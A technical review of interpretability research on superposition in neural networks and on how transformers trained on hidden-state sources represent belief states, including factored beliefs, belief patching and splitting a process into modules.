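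Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough bits to specify the list. Specifying the order of a million pairs takes about 18 million bits. A layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ outputs has $m^2$ weights, so at one bit per weight the layer would need about 4,300 neurons. For a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, the width must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{d' \log d'}$, and Adler and Shavit construct networks that come close to this bound. The bound applies to an architecture that must handle every list, so a network for a single list with a regular pattern could be much smaller.

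Hänni and colleagues (2024) show how neurons can share such a computation. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. A readout detects whether a particular pair is active by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features. According to Shi and colleagues, suitable random layers make every pair readable in this way without training. Finding a combined feature with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

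### The dispute over compressed computation

Constructions show what networks could do, but training may not produce such networks. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have found a trained example. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. It achieved a lower loss than a network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the rest.

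Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network carried its inputs along random directions that weren't quite at right angles, so each input leaked into the outputs for the others. The neurons' target was in effect

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ corrects the leak. Fitting the linear term $Mx$ accounted for the gain. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared, and a network trained with the leak lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further without one. The gain also grew with the size of $M$, up to a point. They don't claim a full explanation of the learned weights. A solution built from $M$ alone beat the 50-function baseline but not the trained network.

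A follow-up by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found a version of the task that does seem to qualify as computation in superposition. They removed the leak and trained on the fourth power of the error. Under squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the others. Under the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than that of the solution that learns only half. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. One error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as 16 errors of size one half, compared with four under squared error.

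Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. When they moved the activation values that one feature produced to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

The width, the sparsity and the functions to compute were the same in both cases, so the loss determined whether the network used superposition. Borobia and colleagues saw a similar difference in their trained networks, where squared error led to 19 to 32 times the minimum interference and the fourth power led to almost exactly the minimum. Squared error doesn't always prevent sharing, since Elhage and colleagues found sharing in a toy model trained with it. Language models minimise the logarithmic loss described in the first section, so these experiments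 don't settle whether language models use superposition.

### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to measure superposition in networks whose features nobody knows in advance. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer of $N$ neurons and calculate $p_i$, the share of the total activation that belongs to latent $i$. The number of effective features $F$ and the degree of superposition $\psi$ are then

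$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

Ten latents with equal shares count as ten effective features, and rarely used latents count for less. Bereska and colleagues use the term "superposition" when $\psi$ exceeds 1.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models that passed 20 features through five neurons. The estimates from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the models' weights. For one early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, they report 5,600 effective features in one part of the paper and 10,000 in another. Both figures are more than ten times the number of dimensions.

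Transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences showed little or no superposition. The reversal network used about 12 effective features and the sorting network about 10. As Bereska and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, $\psi$ rose to 1 and then stopped, and further compression made the networks fail. They think this is because these tasks need most features on every input, so interference would be constant.

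They also followed a network learning to add numbers modulo 53. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they suddenly generalise, a change known as grokking. The number of effective features fell sharply when this network generalised. Bereska and colleagues suggest that it had replaced a large lookup table with a compact rule. If so, finding a shorter description of the task reduced superposition, contrary to the worry that compression must mix features.

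Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, affects superposition and polysemanticity differently. Earlier work found that it makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several of them. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half, perhaps because the redundant copies take up capacity.

Bereska and colleagues describe $F$ as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but $F$ can be smaller than that minimum. If three independent features have shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, $F$ is about 1.1. In a layer of two neurons, $\psi$ is then about 0.56, even though three directions in two dimensions must overlap. The measure also depends on the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, $F$ kept growing as the dictionary grew. Comparisons between networks measured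 in the same way, which Bereska and colleagues recommend, are safer than absolute counts.

### Discarding information and crowding it

A minimal sufficient statistic and a superposed code can both look mixed, but for different reasons. The coin counter $s$ discards the order of the tosses, which isn't needed for forecasting and can't be recovered from $s$. A superposed code keeps more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be orthogonal, but later layers can still use them.

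Superposition doesn't necessarily lose information. If a network stores two yes-or-no features as $h = f_1 + 2f_2$, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3. The two directions lie on the same line, yet $h$ determines both features exactly. Information is lost when different combinations give the same $h$, or when the decoder or the numerical precision can't distinguish them.

The information a network keeps therefore doesn't determine how the network arranges it. Suppose a process's minimal sufficient statistic consists of 100 rare yes-or-no features. A layer with 100 dimensions could give each feature its own direction, and a layer with 50 could use superposition. If both codes represent every combination of features differently, they are equally minimal in distinctions and in bits, like the two codes for the pair of even processes.

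Minimality favours features sharing dimensions only when it means using few dimensions, and only if the features are sparse. With dense features, the toy model dropped the less important ones, and the sorting and reversal networks failed. So superposition supports premise 2, that minimal representations entangle features, only for networks with limited width and sparse features, and it doesn't follow from the pressure to predict well with as little information as possible.

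### When a better decoder is enough

Superposition is just a decoding problem when a researcher knows the feature directions and no two feature combinations that occur in practice give the same activations. A linear probe may fail where a threshold, a ReLU or sparse optimisation succeeds.

Sometimes different combinations of features do give the same activations. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly. But when all three are equally active, their directions cancel and $h$ is zero, just as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart from $h$. This is a smaller problem for explaining the network itself, because if later layers receive only $h$, nothing they compute can depend on the difference.

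Not knowing the feature directions is a greater obstacle. The width guarantees assume that the decoder is given $W$, but researchers studying a trained network have to estimate it. An estimated dictionary can reconstruct the activations well and still contain the wrong directions, as often happens with sparse autoencoders.

Even a perfect dictionary of features would leave interference in the weights between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider a researcher who knows the correct features in two successive layers and calculates the weight from each feature in the first to each feature in the second. Many unrelated pairs get a non-zero weight because the features share dimensions. When Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a toy network from different random starts, the useful weights were positive in both copies, while these interference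 weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

Discarding all the small weights doesn't solve this, because useful and interference weights can be the same size. Removing each weight in turn and measuring the effect on the loss would be more reliable, but with ten million features in each layer, there would be $10^{14}$ weights to test. Interference weights also affect what the network does, so a complete causal account would have to include them. They may help explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool the network.

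Olah and colleagues call their results very preliminary, but suspect that interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing how a network works across all inputs. The problem is smaller for a single input, because few features are active and most of these unwanted connections carry no signal, so their group has concentrated on tracing causes one input at a time.

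## Belief states inside trained transformers

Researchers studying a trained network usually have to estimate which directions in its activations matter. But if they generate the training data from a small hidden source, they can work out in advance what an optimal predictor must track and then look for it. Several groups have used this approach to test whether a network trained only to predict the next token develops belief states about the source.

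### The first experiment

Shai and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 2024, with the Mess3 process, whose beliefs form a fractal in a triangle. Their transformer had four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it read up to ten letters at a time. After training, they ran every possible input through it. For each input $i$ they recorded the residual stream vector $a_i$ and calculated the correct belief $b_i$. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and the vector $c$ that minimise

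$$\sum_i \lVert b_i - (W a_i + c) \rVert^2.$$

This amounts to looking for a flat two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional space that matches the triangle. In the last layer, the projected points reproduced the fractal with an average squared error of about 0.0004.

The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the prediction loss fell, so it didn't come from the architecture or the random starting weights. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When Shai and colleagues assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, which shows that the method can't produce a fractal from arbitrary data.

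The fractal makes the result look more surprising than it is. Shai and colleagues chose Mess3 because its intricate pattern makes a demanding test, but many hidden sources produce similar fractals. Any network that stores the three probabilities linearly will show the fractal, so the picture is evidence only of linear storage.

Another difficulty with Mess3 is that it can't show whether a network keeps anything beyond the next-letter forecast. In Mess3, the forecast is a linear function of the belief and determines it exactly, so a network that stored only the forecast would store the belief too. A linear fit isn't quite guaranteed, because the unembedding needs the logarithms of the forecast probabilities. But we should still expect something close to the belief in the last layer of any accurate predictor.

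### Beliefs that share a forecast

In a second process from the same study, different beliefs can lead to the same next-bit forecast. The random-random-XOR process, or RRXOR, emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows where the cycle begins and has just seen the first random bit. The next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. But if the next bit is 1, the bit after it will be the opposite of the first. An observer who saw a 0 and one who saw a 1 therefore have the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for the next two bits taken together. An observer who joins at an unknown point can hold 36 different beliefs, many of which have the same next-bit forecast.

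Shai and colleagues found the RRXOR beliefs when they joined the vectors from all the layers into one long vector. They didn't find them in any single layer, including the last. They then measured how far apart the network placed each pair of beliefs. The distances between the true beliefs explained these measurements much better ($R^2 = 0.95$) than the distances between the next-bit forecasts did ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had separated contexts that have the same next-bit forecast.

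The absence of these distinctions from the last layer makes sense, because only the next-bit forecast has to reach the unembedding, so the network can merge beliefs that give the same forecast before that point. It is less clear why no earlier layer held all of the distinctions.

Training on the next token can reward such distinctions because they affect the loss at later positions. In a recurrent network, all information about the past must pass through the current hidden state, so an optimal state has to preserve every difference that affects later predictions. A transformer can look back at earlier positions instead, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious there. Rather than rely on next-token training alone to produce a sufficient summary of the history, Teoh and colleagues add an objective called next-latent prediction, in which the transformer also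 learns to predict its own next hidden state. Linear storage isn't necessary either, since a hand-built transformer solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The RRXOR result is therefore a finding about the solution that training reached, which low loss alone didn't require.

It also depends on a more flexible regression. The joined vector contains at least 256 numbers, and RRXOR has fewer than 1,300 possible contexts of up to ten symbols, while Mess3 has more than 88,000. With so few contexts, a regression on that many numbers can fit quantities that the network does not distinctly represent. But the fit improved as the loss fell, which is some evidence that training produced it.

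### What one attention layer can compute

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, and each update depends on the result of the previous one. An attention layer processes all positions in parallel, so it can't carry out this chain of updates directly. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a single-layer transformer does instead.

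At position $d$, an attention head adds to the residual stream the vector

$$\sum_{s \le d} A_{d,s}\, v_s,$$

where $v_s$ is a vector computed from position $s$ alone, and the attention weights $A_{d,s}$ are non-negative and sum to 1. In the first layer, $v_s$ can reflect only the token at position $s$ and the position itself. Piotrowski and colleagues imposed the same restriction on belief updating. Their "constrained belief" about the current hidden state $S_d$ starts from the probabilities before any token arrives and adds a separate correction for each token $z_s$:

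$$r_d = \Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s \le d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

In the Mess3 family, the source moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ per step. Every step therefore shrinks any departure from equal probabilities by the factor $\zeta = 1 - 3x$, an eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions between hidden states. If $u_z$ is the correction for a token $z$ that has just arrived, the formula becomes

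$$r_d = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) + \sum_{s \le d} \zeta^{\,d-s}\, u_{z_s}.$$

With $x = 0.15$ and each state emitting its own letter with probability 0.6, $\zeta = 0.55$ and the correction for a new A is (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). After an A and then a B, the constrained belief is (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), while Bayes' rule gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The difference grows when letters repeat. After a long run of As, the constrained probability of state 1 reaches 0.926, while the correct value is 0.818. The constrained value is too high because the sum adds the same correction for each new A, although an A that earlier As had made likely carries less new information.

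Piotrowski and colleagues then matched the terms of this formula to the terms of the attention sum. The match implies that attention should be multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, whatever the letters are, and that the vectors $v_s$ for a given letter should all be parallel. A trained transformer met both predictions closely, and its vectors for the three letters pointed toward the three corners of the triangle. After attention, the activations formed the fractal of constrained beliefs, which differs visibly from the correct one. The MLP, a small network that processes each position on its own, then transformed this fractal into the correct shape.

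A more surprising prediction is that sources that change state often require two attention heads. When $x$ exceeds 1/3, $\zeta$ is negative, so a letter's influence changes sign with every step. A single head can't reproduce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. Two heads can, if one attends to tokens an even number of steps back, the other attends to tokens an odd number of steps back, and their vectors point in opposite directions. In the experiments, transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, while in those with two, the heads split the tokens as predicted.

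The theory gives the wrong sign for the token embeddings at the first two positions and has no formula for what the MLP does. It matches best when each state emits its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, but the 2024 experiment used 0.85. The formula also fails for RRXOR. An observer learns something about the current hidden state from one bit, but that information is gone a step later, because either value leaves the exclusive-or equally likely to be 0 or 1. Under the formula, attention therefore has no information to collect from earlier bits. Yet transformers learn RRXOR, so they must combine bits in a way that a sum of separate corrections can't describe.

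For Mess3, at least, the geometry of the intermediate layer depends on both the data and the architecture, so knowing the causal states is not enough to predict it. A researcher who looked for the correct beliefs in that layer would find a distorted copy and might conclude that the network had learned the process badly.

### A state of the world, then a forecast

Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, found a clearer division between stages. Their data came from random walks on a grid, in which a walker takes 20 steps left, right, up or down and must finish at a set point, with every permitted path equally likely. The time and the walker's position are enough to predict the rest of the walk, but predicting only the next step requires less information. In one version, obstacles leave only "up" and "down" available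 at three positions. The probabilities of these two steps are the same at all three positions, but the walks that follow differ.

Small transformers trained on the first eight steps reached the lowest possible loss. The first attention layer computed the walker's position by giving all the steps so far roughly equal weight. Each step contributed one of four vectors arranged like the points of a compass, so the average was proportional to the walker's displacement divided by the time. A separate component tracked the time, roughly as its logarithm. Later layers used these coordinates to predict the next step.

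Probes recovered these coordinates after attention. Brenner and colleagues also ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the activations after attention from only the two displacements and the logarithm of the time. The $R^2$ was between 0.86 and 0.99. This is closer to a test of minimality, because unrelated information in the activations would have lowered the $R^2$. Piotrowski and colleagues have similar evidence for Mess3, where beliefs need two dimensions. In the four settings for which they give figures, three dimensions captured between 89 and 99 per cent of the variation in the final activations.

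The three positions that share a next-step forecast were still represented separately after attention, although most of the compression had already happened. Without obstacles, the 65,536 possible eight-step sequences end at only 81 positions, and averaging the steps discards their order. Brenner and colleagues attribute the extra detail to the architecture, since attention can easily compute the position regardless of what the forecast requires.

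They also compared networks trained on different versions of the walk, using a similarity score that ignores rotations. After attention, most pairs scored 0.95 to 0.97, even though their walks had different endpoints or obstacles. The scores dropped sharply after the MLP, in one pair from 0.82 to 0.43. The early layer thus held a description of the grid that suited all the tasks, and later layers adapted it to a particular task.

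Sixty recurrent networks trained on the same walks reached the same loss without this separation. Probes could recover the coordinates from their hidden states, but the coordinates accounted for only part of the activity. Networks that predict equally well can therefore differ in how easy their representations are to recognise, which is evidence against the idea that predictive pressure alone determines legibility. The grid is an easy case, however, because the observed steps determine the walker's position exactly, so the walk has no hidden state to be uncertain about.

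### States that are not probabilities

So far every belief has been a list of probabilities over a finite set of hidden states, but for some sources no such list exists. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on data that a classical source could generate exactly only if it had infinitely many hidden states.

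One of their sources, the Bloch Walk, emits four tokens and can run on a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory. An observer's knowledge of the qubit comes down to two numbers, $b_x$ and $b_z$, which give a point in a disc. With the settings in the experiment, the forecasts are

$$\Pr(0), \Pr(1) = \tfrac14 \pm 0.069\, b_z, \qquad \Pr(2), \Pr(3) = \tfrac14 \pm 0.069\, b_x.$$

Each token updates the point by multiplying it by a fixed matrix and then dividing, as Bayes' rule updates a belief. If the observer starts at the centre and sees a 0, $b_z$ rises to 0.275, and the chance of another 0 rises from 0.25 to 0.269. A classical model with finitely many states confines beliefs to a shape with finitely many corners, one for each state of certainty, whereas in the quantum model the states of certainty form the entire edge of the disc.

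The networks were ordinary and ran on ordinary computers. They can hold such a state because their activations are real numbers (at finite precision) that don't have to behave like probabilities. A general state of $N$ qubits may need up to $4^N$ dimensions, so these networks are no substitute for a quantum computer.

Riechers and colleagues also trained networks on the Moon process, which no finite classical or quantum source can generate but a three-dimensional linear model can. In such a model, multiplying matrices gives correct probabilities for sequences of tokens, but the internal numbers needn't be probabilities. The table compares their four sources, and the dimensions it lists include one that normalisation fixes.

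| Source | Tokens | Finite classical source | Finite quantum source | Dimensions of linear model | Next-token forecast determines the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | yes, 3 states | yes | 3 | yes |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | no | yes, one qubit | 3 | yes |
| FRDN | 2 | no | yes, one three-level system | 4 | no |
| Moon | 3 | no | no | 3 | yes |

A linear map from the activations recovered the correct states in transformers and in three kinds of recurrent network, and it fitted untrained networks much worse. In tests on a transformer and one type of recurrent network, the similarities between pairs of recovered states matched the theory with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00. For comparison, Riechers and colleagues tried a classical approximation that predicts from the last three tokens. $R^2$ fell to between 0.42 and 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and to 0.36 for the Moon process.

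That classical approximation is a weak comparison. Three tokens are enough to determine its state, so it has no graded beliefs for the network to match, and a classical model with many hidden states might have done better. The Bloch Walk also has the same difficulty as Mess3. The difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1 gives $b_z$ directly, and the difference between those of 2 and 3 gives $b_x$. Even the logarithms of these probabilities are linear in $b_x$ and $b_z$ to within about 3 per cent. Almost any accurate predictor would therefore contain the disc.

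FRDN is a better test because its next-token forecast is one number, while describing its state takes three. Riechers and colleagues report that all four kinds of network also represented FRDN's states linearly. There are at most 510 contexts of up to eight tokens, and the regression used 256 activations for each, so the contrast with untrained networks is more informative than the closeness of the fit.

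If the result holds, what counts as minimal depends on which models are allowed. The smallest classical source for the Bloch Walk is infinite, the smallest quantum one is a single qubit, and a linear model needs only two free numbers. The causal states are the same in every case because they depend only on the data. The smaller models use fewer dimensions, but their states are harder to interpret. In Mess3, each coordinate of a belief is the probability that the source is in a particular state, whereas in the Moon process the coordinates needn't be the probability of anything. Simplex, the research organisation behind several of these experiments, acknowledges this difficulty, although such states serve the same purpose in forecasting.

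### Presence, use and scale

Like any probe, these regressions can show that belief states are present in a transformer, but not that the transformer uses them. Shai and colleagues say that they didn't test whether their transformer used its beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates. Piotrowski and colleagues come closer to showing use, because their theory accounts for the attention weights and vectors that build the representation. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested use directly by replacing beliefs inside trained transformers. In the main experiment, the transformers' forecasts changed as predicted, though the method didn't work for every process.

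Even evidence that a transformer uses a belief state would not show which hidden mechanism produced the data. The quiet-ready source has two versions that generate identical sequences, and an observer's belief under one is always a fixed multiple of the belief under the other, so a linear probe would fit both equally well. A researcher who labels a direction "the probability that the source is ready" takes the label from the model that generated the data, which the researcher already knew. Nobody has such knowledge of the processes that produce ordinary text.

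The sources in the 2024 study were also very small, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that in a game such as chess, the belief state corresponds to the board position, and that a distribution over all possible positions would have far more dimensions than the residual stream. A transformer could then hold the belief only in compressed form, and their theory doesn't yet predict what it would keep.

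## Whether transformers keep independent factors apart

As the number of factors grows, a joint belief about them soon needs more dimensions than a residual stream has. A network can avoid this if it can track each factor separately. Researchers have tested whether transformers do this by training them on data with known independent factors. This is the most direct test of premise 2, the claim that minimal representations entangle separate factors.

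### A tetrahedron and a square

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai and colleagues start with two copies of the quiet-ready source running side by side. Each source is either quiet or ready, so the pair has four joint states. A joint belief assigns a probability to each state. These probabilities sum to 1, so three numbers determine them, and every possible belief is a point in a tetrahedron.

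A factored belief contains only two numbers, the probability that the first source is ready and the probability that the second is, so it is a point in a square. If an observer has seen one 0 since the first source's last 1 and two 0s since the second's, the factored belief is (1/2, 2/3). Multiplying the sources' probabilities gives the joint belief, which is 1/3 for both ready, 1/6 for only the first, 1/3 for only the second and 1/6 for neither.

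If every joint belief is a product of this kind, the beliefs all lie on a curved surface inside the tetrahedron, and each point on the surface matches one point in the square. The two forms then carry the same information. But the surface isn't flat, so a network that stores the joint probabilities linearly needs three dimensions, while the factored form needs two. If the belief about factor $n$ has $d_n$ components, the general counts are

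$$D_{\text{joint}} = \prod_n d_n - 1, \qquad D_{\text{factored}} = \sum_n (d_n - 1).$$

Ten factors with three hidden states each would take 59,048 dimensions in the joint form and 20 in the factored form.

### When separate beliefs lose nothing

The factored form can lose information. Suppose a source has two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a token shows only whether they agree. After the token "agree", each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the factored belief hasn't changed, but the joint belief now rules out two of the four combinations. If a later token reveals the first bit, only a predictor with the joint belief can work out the second.

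Shai and colleagues call a source conditionally independent if the matrix for each token splits into one matrix per factor:

$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \dots \otimes T_N^{(x)}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. For two factors with beliefs $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, the update before normalisation is

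$$(\eta_1 \otimes \eta_2)\,(T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)}) = (\eta_1 T_1^{(x)}) \otimes (\eta_2 T_2^{(x)}).$$

Each token therefore updates each belief separately. If the joint belief starts as a product, it stays one, and the factored form loses nothing.

The factors don't have to be fully independent. One factor's output may change another factor's transition probabilities, as long as the observer can see that output and so knows which probabilities apply.

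Uncertainty also makes $(a, b)$ a smaller code than $(a, a \oplus b)$, although the two are equally small when both bits are known. Suppose a predictor assigns independent probabilities to $a$ and $b$, and $a$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Then $a \oplus b$ is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the probability that $b = 1$. Storing separate probabilities for $a$ and $a \oplus b$ would therefore lose all the information about $b$, and keeping it would take a third number. So when the factors are conditionally independent, the code with the fewest dimensions keeps them separate, which is the opposite of premise 2.

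### Five factors behind 433 tokens

To test whether training produces this smaller code, Shai and colleagues combined three Mess3 processes with two Bloch Walks. At each step, each Mess3 process emits one of three symbols and each Bloch Walk emits one of four. A single token represents each combination of five symbols, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. The transformer receives only token numbers, so nothing in its input indicates that a token stands for five separate symbols.

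In the joint form, 135 of the 242 dimensions hold 95 per cent of the variance in the correct beliefs, while the factored form has 10 dimensions in all. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions held 95 per cent of the variance, down from about 100 before training. A linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five factors.

The main transformer had a residual stream of 120 dimensions, too few for the complete joint form. But a transformer with 480 dimensions also learned the factored form, so lack of space doesn't explain the result. The result didn't depend on sequence length either, since Shai and colleagues found much the same with 33 and 101 tokens as with eight. When they linked the five factors in a chain, so that earlier outputs changed how later factors behaved, 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance.

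They then checked whether different factors used different directions. They varied one factor's symbols while holding the other four factors fixed, and counted the dimensions in which the activations changed. The counts for the five factors added up to 14, while all the changes together occupied 12 dimensions, so the factors shared few directions. This comparison can't show that the directions are perpendicular, because two lines 10 degrees apart also span two dimensions. A second, more informative measurement averages the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces, giving 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. During training, this overlap fell sharply for all ten pairs of factors, but only in each factor's two main directions. The remaining directions carried little variance.

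Part of this result follows from how a transformer makes forecasts. The five factors are independent, so the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \Pr(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{5} \log \Pr(z_n).$$

The unembedding computes log-probabilities from a linear function of the last vector. An accurate forecast therefore needs a sum of five separate contributions, which vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions. Any accurate predictor should have these dimensions after its last block of layers, where Shai and colleagues measured the activations. They also found that the network carried little else there. The token embeddings, the vectors the transformer starts with, are better evidence of a general tendency to factor. They had about 12 substantial dimensions, and different dimensions grouped the tokens by the symbols of different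 factors.

The last 5 per cent of the variance could also contain many weak dimensions, and the regression is again evidence that the information is present but not that the transformer uses it. As in the earlier experiments on Mess3 and the Bloch Walk alone, the next-symbol forecast determines the belief, so this experiment can't show whether a transformer would keep factors separate when it has to remember something that doesn't affect the next token.

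Recurrent networks gave a less clear result. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions matched the transformer, but one with 64 needed about 16 dimensions to explain 95 per cent of the variance. Both were much closer to the factored form than to the joint one.

The network represented different factors in nearly perpendicular directions, but the directions for beliefs within one factor overlapped. In a Mess3 triangle, the corners lie 120 degrees apart as seen from the centre, and contexts that lead to similar forecasts have vectors pointing in similar directions. Shai and colleagues argue that this overlap encodes the similarity of the forecasts. The network used only about 11 of its 120 dimensions, so the overlap isn't a response to crowding. They offer it as a counterexample to the assumption that all concepts would be perpendicular if a network had enough dimensions, an assumption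 they trace to the work on toy models of superposition. The result establishes a cause of overlap other than crowding but doesn't show how much of the overlap in language models comes from it.

### Noise that ties the factors together

In another set of experiments, Shai and colleagues randomly replaced some of the tokens, so that the factored form was no longer exact. For example, suppose all four combinations of two bits are equally likely, and half of all tokens are random replacements. If a token shows "1, 1", the probability that both bits are 1 is 0.625. Each bit has a 0.75 probability of being 1, and multiplying these gives 0.5625. The two beliefs are correlated because both depend on whether the token was genuine.

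Shai and colleagues trained transformers with up to half of the tokens replaced. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 per cent noise, the activations stayed close to the factored form. With 10 per cent or more, they later spread into additional dimensions and the predictions improved.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, even at the expense of accuracy. But the order of learning may have a simpler explanation. If learning the separate beliefs reduces the loss a lot and learning the correlations reduces it only a little more, the networks would probably learn the separate beliefs first. The later expansion shows that the networks abandoned the factored form when doing so reduced the loss enough.

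### Replacing one agent's belief

Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether a transformer uses its separate beliefs by changing one and leaving the other alone. Their data came from two simulated agents, each taking the other's output as its input. They prove that if an observer sees all the outputs and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents, those beliefs stay independent.

In the main experiment, one agent was based on Mess3 and the other on a source with two hidden states. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. In a version with the roles swapped, probes on an untrained network reached 0.83, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that training produced the representation.

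The intervention, which they call belief patching, began with a regression that predicts the final-layer vector $h$ from the two beliefs:

$$h \approx c + E_1 b_1 + E_2 b_2.$$

They took a belief $b_1'$ from the same position in another sequence and added $E_1(b_1' - b_1)$ to the vector. The transformer then computed its forecast from the edited vector. They compared this forecast with the correct one for an observer who holds the new belief about the first agent and the old belief about the second.

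The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original forecast and this target. Partial edits, which mixed the old and new beliefs, also moved the forecast to roughly the right place, closing 81 to 99 per cent of the gap.

The choice of regression was crucial because the directions a probe used to read a belief were almost perpendicular to the directions in which the activations changed with that belief. Editing the activations along the probe's directions might have had little effect, and a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the transformer did not use its beliefs.

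Patching worked less well in loops that contained the quiet-ready source. Three of the four edits there closed 69 to 90 per cent of the gap between the forecast and the target, and the fourth widened it. Ehrlich and colleagues have no explanation for this.

In these experiments, the subspaces that encoded different agents' beliefs overlapped. Between 13 and 58 per cent of the subspace for one agent's belief lay within the subspace for the others. In most cases the edits still changed the forecast as if only one belief had changed, so the overlap didn't prevent separate control. It helped that the researchers knew the correct beliefs and could fit the directions for all the agents together.

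The intervention also took place at the final layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the unembedding. The result therefore shows that the transformer's output depends on these beliefs, but not that earlier layers use them to update one another.

Two further experiments tested when factoring helps. In the first, up to five agents passed symbols around a ring, as in the children's game of telephone. Joint beliefs about $N$ agents have $9^N - 1$ dimensions, while factored beliefs have $8N$. For five agents, that is 59,048 and 40. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance in the transformer's activations differed by at most one from the number needed for the factored beliefs. The joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

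In the second case, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's outputs. The observer then has to average over what the hidden agent might have done, and each possibility implies a different belief about the other agent, so the beliefs about the two agents become correlated. In one example, capturing 95 per cent of the variance in the correct beliefs took 8 dimensions when both agents were visible and 22 when either was hidden. Trained transformers needed an average of 16 with both visible and 27 or 28 with one hidden. They needed more dimensions with one agent hidden in all ten comparisons, but the difference disappeared when the threshold was 80 per cent of the variance.

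So a network with less information can need a larger and more mixed representation. In this case the entanglement comes from information missing from the data, and a network could remove it only by predicting less accurately.

### Finding the parts of a process

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the parts in advance. Choosing parts for an unfamiliar process is harder, partly because it can always be divided in some way. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. This description needs fewer dimensions only if both agents are simple enough.

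*From monoliths to modules* gives a procedure for splitting a transducer, a model with inputs and outputs, into modules that influence one another in only one direction. It looks for the smallest group of outputs and hidden variables that everything else could drive, separates that group as a module, and repeats the search on what remains. The test for a module is whether its current hidden state and future inputs make the past irrelevant to its future. In symbols, the procedure requires

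$$\sum_t I(\text{module's future};\ \text{past} \mid \text{module's state at } t,\ \text{future inputs}) = 0.$$

The paper illustrates this with an imagined Mars rover. The camera images depend on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so the images and the position form the first module. The battery voltage and the internal temperature form a second module together, because temperature affects the battery's efficiency and the heater needs battery power. The outside temperature and the sunlight depend only on the weather, which makes a third module.

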